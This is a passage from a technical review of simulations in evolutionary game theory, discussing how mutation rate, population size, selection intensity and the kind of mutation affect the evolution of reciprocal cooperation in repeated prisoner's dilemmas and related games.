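With inherited mutation, players who try GTFT keep using it until they next revise their strategy, and others can copy them, which is how GTFT accumulates in a population of defectors. Players who reciprocate only by chance haven't adopted the strategy, so others can't copy it from them. Non-inherited variation can therefore protect reciprocators but cannot build up a group of them.

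### Do mutants threaten reciprocators just as much?

Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that a suitable mixture of mutants can overturn any pure strategy. Their result seems to conflict with this explanation, because if every population is vulnerable, it is not obvious why mutation should favour cooperation.

Tkadlec and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns which mixtures could overturn a strategy, whereas their simulations show what happens when mutants keep arising at random. They found more cooperation with reactive, memory-1 and memory-2 strategies, so they describe the effect of mutation as asymmetric.

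Every population can have a weakness even if mutants exploit some weaknesses much more often than others. In the three-strategy example, GTFT starts gaining on ALLD once it makes up 26% of the population, while ALLD must reach 74% to start gaining on GTFT. The easier route to defection is through ALLC, but the defectors that mutation supplies make that route harder.

But the asymmetry depends on the value of q. With q = 0.2 instead of 0.1, GTFT needs 58% and ALLD only 42%, so defectors are harder to displace. The simulations with larger sets of strategies matter because they show that the advantage for cooperation does not depend on choosing a favourable q in advance.

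Spichtig and Egas (2019), in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, give a reason to expect mutation to favour defectors instead. They distinguish between the payoff players get from new mutants and the payoff from those mutants' descendants. If mutants are, on average, no more likely to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector, ALLD earns the most from new mutants, because cooperating with them lowers a player's payoff and brings nothing extra in return.

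The same is true in the simulations of direct reciprocity. Against a partner who has just picked one of the three strategies at random, ALLD earns 0.37 and GTFT only 0.18. Because players who adopt GTFT keep it and others copy it, reciprocators eventually meet each other often enough for GTFT to gain on ALLD. In Spichtig and Egas' terms, this is an indirect effect of mutation.

Spichtig and Egas looked for indirect effects in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, where players could use any deterministic strategy. There were 128 strategies for three rounds and 32,768 for four. Players each scored 3 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. When players scored only 0.05 for mutual defection, moderate mutation made populations playing three rounds cycle between ALLD and a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then always defects. The latter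 strategy peaked at 54% of the population.

The strategy that cooperates once did well by exploiting defectors who always defect against each other but cooperate later if a partner cooperates in the first round. Among defectors, these players get the same payoff as ALLD, so mutation can increase their numbers. In a population where everyone else also defects, the strategy that cooperates once can invade when these players make up about 1%. The required share rises to 25% when the payoff for mutual defection is 1, and the cycles did not appear at that payoff.

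The result supports the idea that mutants' descendants can undermine ALLD even when new mutants favour it, but there was little mutual cooperation. With a fixed number of rounds, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, so mutation cannot help players reach a stable cooperative population. The asymmetry that Tkadlec and colleagues report therefore requires a game in which reciprocators can sustain cooperation once they are common.

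The effect may also depend on which strategies mutants tend to adopt. In all of Tkadlec and colleagues' main simulations, mutants were equally likely to adopt any available strategy. García and Traulsen found that other plausible patterns of mutation reduced cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as well as in the public goods game mentioned earlier. Simulating several sets of strategies cannot rule out this dependence if mutants are always drawn uniformly.

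### The comparison with rock-paper-scissors

Tkadlec and colleagues also consider whether their result is an example of a known effect in rock-paper-scissors games, where giving one strategy an advantage can make it less common.

Suppose species A displaces B at rate k<sub>A</sub>, B displaces C at rate k<sub>B</sub>, and C displaces A at rate k<sub>C</sub>. In the standard equations for a large, well-mixed population, the three can coexist when the shares of A, B and C are in the proportions

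$$k_B : k_C : k_A.$$

If all three rates are equal, each species has a third of the population at this balance. If A becomes twice as good at displacing B, the shares of A and B at the balance both fall to 25%, and C's rises to 50%. This is because A now removes more of B, which had been limiting C, and C displaces A.

Conversely, being weak can be an advantage. According to *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations* (2019), the species that is worst at displacing its prey tends to be the most abundant in models of this kind. *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations* (2019) reports that the weakest species is also almost certain to be the survivor in populations of about 1,000 or more, although a different rule applies in small ones.

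ALLD displaces ALLC, ALLC can replace GTFT, and GTFT can displace ALLD. Mutation helps defectors by giving them more ALLC players to exploit, but GTFT gains in the end.

Tkadlec and colleagues think this comparison does not fully explain their result. One reason they give is that mutation changes payoffs and also supplies players whom others can imitate. Another is that the three strategies do not form a true rock-paper-scissors cycle. GTFT and ALLC tie when there are no defectors, and GTFT gains on ALLD only above its invasion barrier.

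GTFT's barrier is a strong reason to doubt that a payoff advantage for defectors could produce the whole effect. In a true rock-paper-scissors cycle, GTFT could spread among defectors from any starting share. Here it needs a share above 26%, and giving ALLD an extra 0.02 per round without any mutation would raise that barrier to 33%, making defectors harder to displace. Mutation overcomes the barrier by supplying more GTFT players, an effect that the rock-paper-scissors explanation doesn't include.

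The rock-paper-scissors comparison fits the protection of reciprocators much better. Defectors help GTFT by reducing the share of ALLC, the strategy that would otherwise replace it. Tkadlec and colleagues' replies therefore rule out rock-paper-scissors as a complete explanation, but not as a description of this part of the process. Testing how much it contributes would require changing defectors' payoffs while keeping the supply of mutants the same. In their checks, they instead changed which strategies were available and how often mutation produced them.

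## How population size, selection and the kind of mutation change the result (2010–2026)

Tkadlec and colleagues mostly simulated populations of 100 or 200 players. To study larger ones, Nowak let each player pick one random partner per generation and play the infinitely repeated game with that partner. Each player can also be picked by others, so each plays two games on average. All players then revise their strategies at the same time, by mutation or by comparing payoffs with a role model. With 100,000 players, a generation takes 100,000 games instead of the roughly five billion needed if everyone played everyone else.

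Nowak also changed which strategies mutation produces. In the 2023 model, mutants were equally likely to adopt any strategy, but in Nowak's simulations, each probability in a new strategy has a one-third chance of being 0.0001, a one-third chance of being 0.9999, and otherwise takes a random value in between. Mutants therefore often play something very close to ALLD or TFT, although no player is ever certain to cooperate or defect.

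### How long cooperation and defection last

Nowak made his most detailed measurements at c/b = 0.95, where cooperation creates very little surplus. Players used memory-1 strategies, with ten runs of 100 million generations per setting. At β = 10, periods of cooperation and defection changed with mutation as follows.

| Players | Defecting spells when mutation is rare | Defecting spells at u ≈ 0.005 | Cooperative spells as u rises |
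|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270,000 generations | a few hundred | only get shorter |
| 500 | order of 100,000 | a few hundred | shorten, then recover to about 15,000 at u ≈ 0.0005, slightly below where they began |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | a few hundred | reach about 50,000 at u ≈ 0.0003, roughly 2.5 times their length under rare mutation |

In a population of 1,000, shortening the defecting spells raises cooperation much more than lengthening the cooperative ones. When mutation is rare, cooperative spells of about 20,000 generations alternate with defecting spells of 80,000, so the population cooperates about 20% of the time. Extending only the cooperative spells to 2.5 times their length would raise this to 38%, while cutting only the defecting spells to 400 generations would raise it to 98%.

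Large populations cooperate more than small ones because their cooperative spells last longer. Defecting spells become equally short at every population size. With β = 100, a population of 1,000 spent over 90% of its time cooperating at any mutation rate u from 0.0003 to 0.04. In a population of 100, cooperation had a much lower and narrower peak, near u = 0.014.

### Are diverse cooperators more resilient in small populations?

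Tkadlec and colleagues concluded that diverse communities of cooperators are more resilient than homogeneous ones, and much of their evidence came from populations of 100. Nowak found that mutation made cooperation end sooner in populations of that size. The two studies differ in the strategies that mutation produces, in how players earn their payoffs and, above all, in the cost of cooperating.

A stable population can forgive at most 30% of defections at c = 0.7, but only 5% at c = 0.95. At c = 0.95, in a population of ALLC and GTFT players (q = 0.01), defectors can spread once ALLC exceeds 4% of the population, which means 5 players out of 100 or 41 out of 1,000.

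The earlier drift calculation gives a single ALLC player a one in 5 chance of spreading to 5 copies when nobody defects. If 1% of players defect, the chance is still about one in 6. In the larger population, the same share of defectors reduces the chance of reaching 41 copies from one in 41 to about one in 470. In this calculation, defectors therefore give a small population almost no protection against ALLC, while mutation keeps adding players who weaken its cooperation.

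At c = 0.7, by contrast, one defector among 100 players more than halves the chance that ALLC spreads far enough to do damage, so the 2023 claim may be right for moderate costs. But Tkadlec and colleagues inferred it from the population's average composition, and a high average can also result from short defecting spells. Measuring the length of cooperative spells at c = 0.7 would settle the question.

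In Nowak's own simulations of memory-2 strategies, larger populations cooperated more. At c/b = 20/21 (about 0.95), the median cooperation rate was 54% with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. He considers the 54% figure consistent with the 2023 simulations, although players in those simulations hardly cooperated at this ratio.

Two differences probably explain the gap. Tkadlec and colleagues allowed only deterministic memory-2 strategies, whereas Nowak let all sixteen probabilities vary. He also fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1, which makes b = 21 and c = 20. At these payoffs, β = 10 is equivalent to β = 210 in a game with b = 1, so selection was far stronger than in the 2023 study.

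### When the cost almost equals the benefit

As c approaches b, two cooperators gain less from each other, while a defector who meets an unconditional cooperator still gains b. At c = 0.99, a stable population can forgive at most 1% of defections. One or two unconditional cooperators are enough to let defectors spread in a strict population of 100, but it takes about a thousand in a population of 100,000.

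At this cost and β = 10, Nowak found that cooperation failed in populations smaller than about 2,500. Above that size, cooperation increased with population size, reaching about 91% at 100,000 players.

The figure of 2,500 is not a general minimum. With stronger selection (β between about 100 and 1,000) and u = 0.01, a population of 1,000 achieved about 93% cooperation at the same cost. Nowak also set u = 10/N when he compared population sizes, giving every population ten mutants per generation. His smallest populations therefore had very high mutation rates (0.1 for 100 players), which would have harmed cooperation whatever their size.

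The highest cost at which he found high cooperation was c/b = 0.997. At 0.998, cooperation fell almost to zero for all three combinations of population size, mutation rate and selection intensity that he tried. Between 0.995 and 0.997, some populations kept cooperating and others did not, even with identical settings.

### Why selection can be too weak or too strong

At c = 0.95, two reciprocators earn at most 0.05 each per round. Under weak selection, a difference this small barely affects which strategy players copy. At β = 1, a defector who earns nothing copies a reciprocator who earns 0.05 with probability 0.51, compared with 0.99 at β = 100. Defectors gain much more by exploiting unconditional cooperators, and this larger gain still affects copying under weak selection. At β = 0.1, Nowak found practically no cooperation at any population size.

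Stronger selection makes cooperation last longer once it exists but harder to establish, because rare reciprocators need some luck to get past their invasion barrier. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.95, a lone GTFT player earns 0.0095 less than the defectors. Based on average payoffs, a defector would copy this player with probability 0.48 at β = 10 and 0.28 at β = 100, but essentially never at β = 10,000.

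A higher mutation rate can partly compensate, because it supplies more reciprocators at the same time. In populations of 1,000, the mutation rate needed for cooperation to prevail more than half the time rose from about 0.0001 at β = 100 to 0.0008 at β = 1,000 and 0.006 at β = 10,000. With 100 players and β = 10,000, no mutation rate kept the population cooperative more than about 15% of the time.

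### The error threshold

Too much mutation makes cooperation collapse. The mutation rate at which random change overwhelms selection is called the error threshold. For 1,000 players with c = 0.95 and β = 100, Nowak found a threshold of about u = 0.05. Above that rate, the population was almost always neither clearly cooperative nor clearly defecting.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold exists and why it depends on the cost. Set b = 1 and suppose a share u of the population has just adopted random strategies, while everyone else is a strict reciprocator. With each reciprocator, another reciprocator earns up to 1 − c more than a defector would. With each random player, a defector earns 1/2 on average and a reciprocator only (1 − c)/2, so the defector is ahead by c/2. Reciprocators have the higher average payoff only if

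$$u<\frac{2(1-c)}{2-c}.$$

This limit is about 9.5% at c = 0.95, 2% at c = 0.99 and 0.6% at c = 0.997. The true threshold should be lower, because many mutants keep their random strategies for more than one generation and because reciprocators need some forgiveness to recover from mistakes. Nowak's figure of 5% fits this.

His results at the highest costs fit the 0.6% limit on the mutation rate less well. He reports high cooperation at c = 0.997 in populations of both 1,000 and 10,000, although the populations of 1,000 had a mutation rate of 1%.

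The likely reason is that the limit assumes players compare average payoffs, whereas Nowak's players compare what they earned in about two games. In any generation, roughly 98% of defectors meet no new mutant and earn almost nothing. At β = 100, each of them has about a 57% chance of copying a reciprocator who earns 0.003 per game. The few defectors who meet an easy target earn far more, but their chance of being copied cannot exceed 100%.

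Judging success from a few games may therefore help cooperation when its cost is extreme. Nowak found that varying the number of partners from 1 to 100 made almost no difference, but the donation games in that test had a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of at most 8/9.

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that high mutation can also shift a population entirely to defection. They placed 1,024 players on a grid, where each played one round per time step with each of its eight neighbours. They used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. In most simulations, 1% of players died at every step, and the offspring of successful players replaced them.

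Each strategy had five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and each probability mutated separately. When offspring could come from anywhere in the population, evolution switched from cooperation to defection at a mutation rate of about 1.5% per probability, which means about 7% of offspring had at least one mutation. When offspring could come only from neighbours, the switch occurred at about 2.5% per probability, or about 12% of offspring.

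Iliopoulos and colleagues also changed the mutation rate during a run. Populations moved from defection to cooperation when the rate fell and back when it rose, which is strong evidence that mutation caused the switch. The researchers argue that reciprocity benefits players only if they can expect to meet the kinds of strategies they have adapted to. Faster replacement of players also favoured defection, because it shortened the games between neighbours.

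Their result covers the range where mutation is too frequent for cooperation to last. Even at a mutation rate of 0.1% per probability, one of their lower rates, about five mutations entered the population each generation. That is far from the rare-mutation limit, where Tkadlec and colleagues found that cooperation also disappears.

### Which strategies mutation can produce

How often reciprocators appear depends on the kind of mutation as well as the number of mutants. When mutation was not biased towards extreme probabilities, Nowak found that populations reached the maximum payoff in few of the games he tried. With the bias, a memory-1 mutant has a 1 in 81 chance of being as close to TFT as the model allows, whereas under uniform mutation only 1 in 10,000 comes even roughly close.

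The bias helps cooperation by producing near-copies of TFT, the strict reciprocators that can most easily displace defectors. It does not favour cooperation directly, since it produces near-copies of ALLD just as often.

Too strong a bias can be harmful. If every probability must be 0.0001 or 0.9999, only sixteen memory-1 strategies remain, and none of them forgives occasionally the way GTFT does. Memory-1 populations failed in many games under this restriction. Memory-2 populations succeeded, probably because their players can forgive by a fixed rule.

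To justify the bias, Nowak cites his earlier work with LaPorte and Hilbe. They traced how selection gradually changes memory-1 strategies from 6,561 starting points at c/b = 0.1. More than 90% of the paths ended at strategies with at least one probability equal to 0 or 1. This result describes the outcome of selection and doesn't show that real mutants tend to start with such strategies.

The weak performance of uniform mutation also does not contradict the 2023 results. Tkadlec and colleagues used it successfully, but mostly at lower costs of cooperation and, as Nowak notes, in much longer simulations. Part of the bias's effect may simply be to help populations find good strategies sooner.

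The result can also depend on how far a mutant may differ from its parent. García and Traulsen studied eight strategies, each defined by its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. Under uniform mutation, any strategy could turn into any other, and TFT was the most common over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection intensity, and populations spent less time cooperating.

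The missing mutation routes help explain this. ALLD and TFT differ in both their opening move and their response to cooperation, so a single small mutation can't turn one into the other. A population of defectors can first drift to suspicious TFT and then mutate to TFT, but this takes time. ALLC can't mutate directly into ALLD either, but it can mutate into a strategy that opens with cooperation and then does the opposite of the partner's last move, which exploits ALLC straight away.

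Most of these results come from models with rare mutation, so they do not show whether moderate mutation still helps when each mutation changes a strategy only slightly. García and Traulsen ran some simulations at a higher mutation rate, and the pattern of mutation also affected the outcome in those.

Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations*, found a similar effect for memory-1 strategies whose probabilities could take any value. They started from a million random strategies and ran the simulations until the populations reached a stable type of behaviour. Populations ended up defecting more often and cooperating less often when mutants differed only slightly from the residents than when mutants could adopt any strategy.

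Small mutations make it hard for a population to leave defection. Near ALLD, the degree of reciprocity is close to zero, so a slightly more reciprocal mutant is still far below the c/b needed to make cooperating with it worthwhile. Cooperation should be hard to leave for the same reason, and Stewart and Plotkin found that it lasted much longer under local mutation if it evolved at all. Small mutations therefore make a population more likely to keep whichever behaviour it reaches, but less likely to reach cooperation.

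Reciprocity may also require several changes at once. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, reciprocity never evolved by itself in ten populations of simulated robots, and most of the robots defected. When the experimenters added an average of one reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations and led to a fairly high level of helping. Selection could therefore maintain reciprocity that ordinary mutation had failed to produce. Models in which a single mutation can produce any strategy leave out this obstacle.

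### A study in which mutation did not help

Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, found the most cooperation in simulations without mutation. They ran eight simulations at each of seven mutation rates, with 100 players and 20 rounds per game. Players made the opposite of their intended move 2% of the time.

| Mutation rate u | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
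|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 82.5% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 78.2% | 75.6% |

In this experiment, mutation reassigned players among ten fixed strategies, although Li and colleagues' software combined evolution with machine learning. The ten strategies were ALLC, ALLD, a random player and seven reciprocators, including TFT, win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-two-tats and two strategies that stop cooperating for good, one after a single defection and the other after two.

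The payoffs were again those of Axelrod's tournaments, and they do not explain the high cooperation by themselves. With these payoffs, GTFT remains an equilibrium only if it forgives at most one third of defections. The limit is the same in the donation game when c/b = 2/3, a ratio at which Tkadlec and colleagues found a large benefit from mutation.

The list of strategies made cooperation much easier. If all ten are equally common and nobody makes mistakes, TFT averages about 2.7 points per round and ALLD only about 2.0, so reciprocators start ahead and have no invasion barrier to overcome.

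Choosing strategies at random from this list would also produce about 75% cooperation without any selection. One of Li and colleagues' lattice simulations started at 71%, but they give a starting level of 42% for their main simulations, which is hard to reconcile with the list. Mutation could raise cooperation only slightly, and even very frequent mutation could not reduce it much.

The decline with mutation is small but probably real. Li and colleagues label the uncertainty of each average as a standard error. If the label is right, the difference between 82.5% and 75.6% could easily be due to chance. But some of the other uncertainties they report are too large to be standard errors of eight cooperation rates, so the figures probably show the variation between simulations instead, which would make chance an unlikely explanation.

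The design also gave mutation little opportunity to end long periods of defection. The simulations began with a mixture of all ten strategies and lasted only hundreds of generations, whereas periods of defection in Nowak's simulations could last more than 100,000. Without mutation, each of Li and colleagues' populations settled on one strategy and could never change. Their result shows that mutation can slightly reduce cooperation that is already well established.

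The same setting may explain why they found no clear effect of population size between 20 and 200 players. When reciprocators have a large advantage from the beginning, a small population can cooperate almost as well as a large one.

### Other games

Nowak also tried 289 games that differ in what a lone cooperator and a lone defector earn. In all of them, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. With 1,000 players, u = 0.01 and memory-1 strategies, populations reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, every stag hunt (where it is best to do the same as one's partner) and every harmony game (where cooperating is always best).

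They often failed in snowdrift games, where a player's best move is the opposite of their partner's. If the payoffs of a lone cooperator and a lone defector add up to more than 2, two players earn the most by taking turns. The players can swap roles every round or keep them for a long time before swapping.

Strategies that keep the same roles tend to spread in random memory-1 populations. They do better than swapping roles at first, but an inefficient version then takes over. In one case, players using the winning strategy keep their roles until someone makes a mistake, then both defect until another mistake. Two such players spend about half their time in mutual defection, yet strategies that swap roles every round cannot invade.

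Nowak calls this the Hold-trap. Populations that started with swapping strategies kept the maximum payoff in the same games, so strategies with one round of memory can maintain the best outcome, though populations using them don't always reach it. With memory-2 strategies, populations of 1,000 reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games.

Nowak got similar results when players revised one at a time and when games lasted 1,000 rounds on average. But when mistakes were frequent, because each probability had to stay between 1% and 99%, populations no longer reached the maximum in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas.

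The table below combines these results with the conditions found in earlier models. The numerical ranges come from particular simulations and change when the other conditions change.

| Condition | Mutation tends to help cooperation | Mutation has little effect or does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Players can reciprocate, or cooperating earns more with some partners | Random partners play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma once |
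| Who meets whom | Anyone can meet anyone | Unconditional cooperators depend on clusters or separate groups |
| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Above about 0.5, where rare mutation leaves most players defecting | Low, so that cooperation is already common, or above about 0.997 |
| Population size | 1,000 or more, where it shortens defection and can prolong cooperation | About 100 at very high costs, where it shortens both |
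| Mutation rate | Around 0.01, with a wider range in large populations | Near 0.0001 or below in small populations, or above the error threshold |
| Selection intensity (b = 1) | β from about 10 to 1,000 | β of 1 or less, or around 10,000 |
| Size of mutations | Mutants can adopt very different strategies | Mutants differ only slightly from their parents |
| Supply of strict reciprocators | A single mutation often produces one | Several mutations are necessary |
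| Memory | One round for prisoner's dilemmas, two for all snowdrift games tested | One round in snowdrift games with a Hold-trap |
| Mistakes | Rare, at about 1 in 10,000 moves | About 1 in 100 moves or more, in some games |
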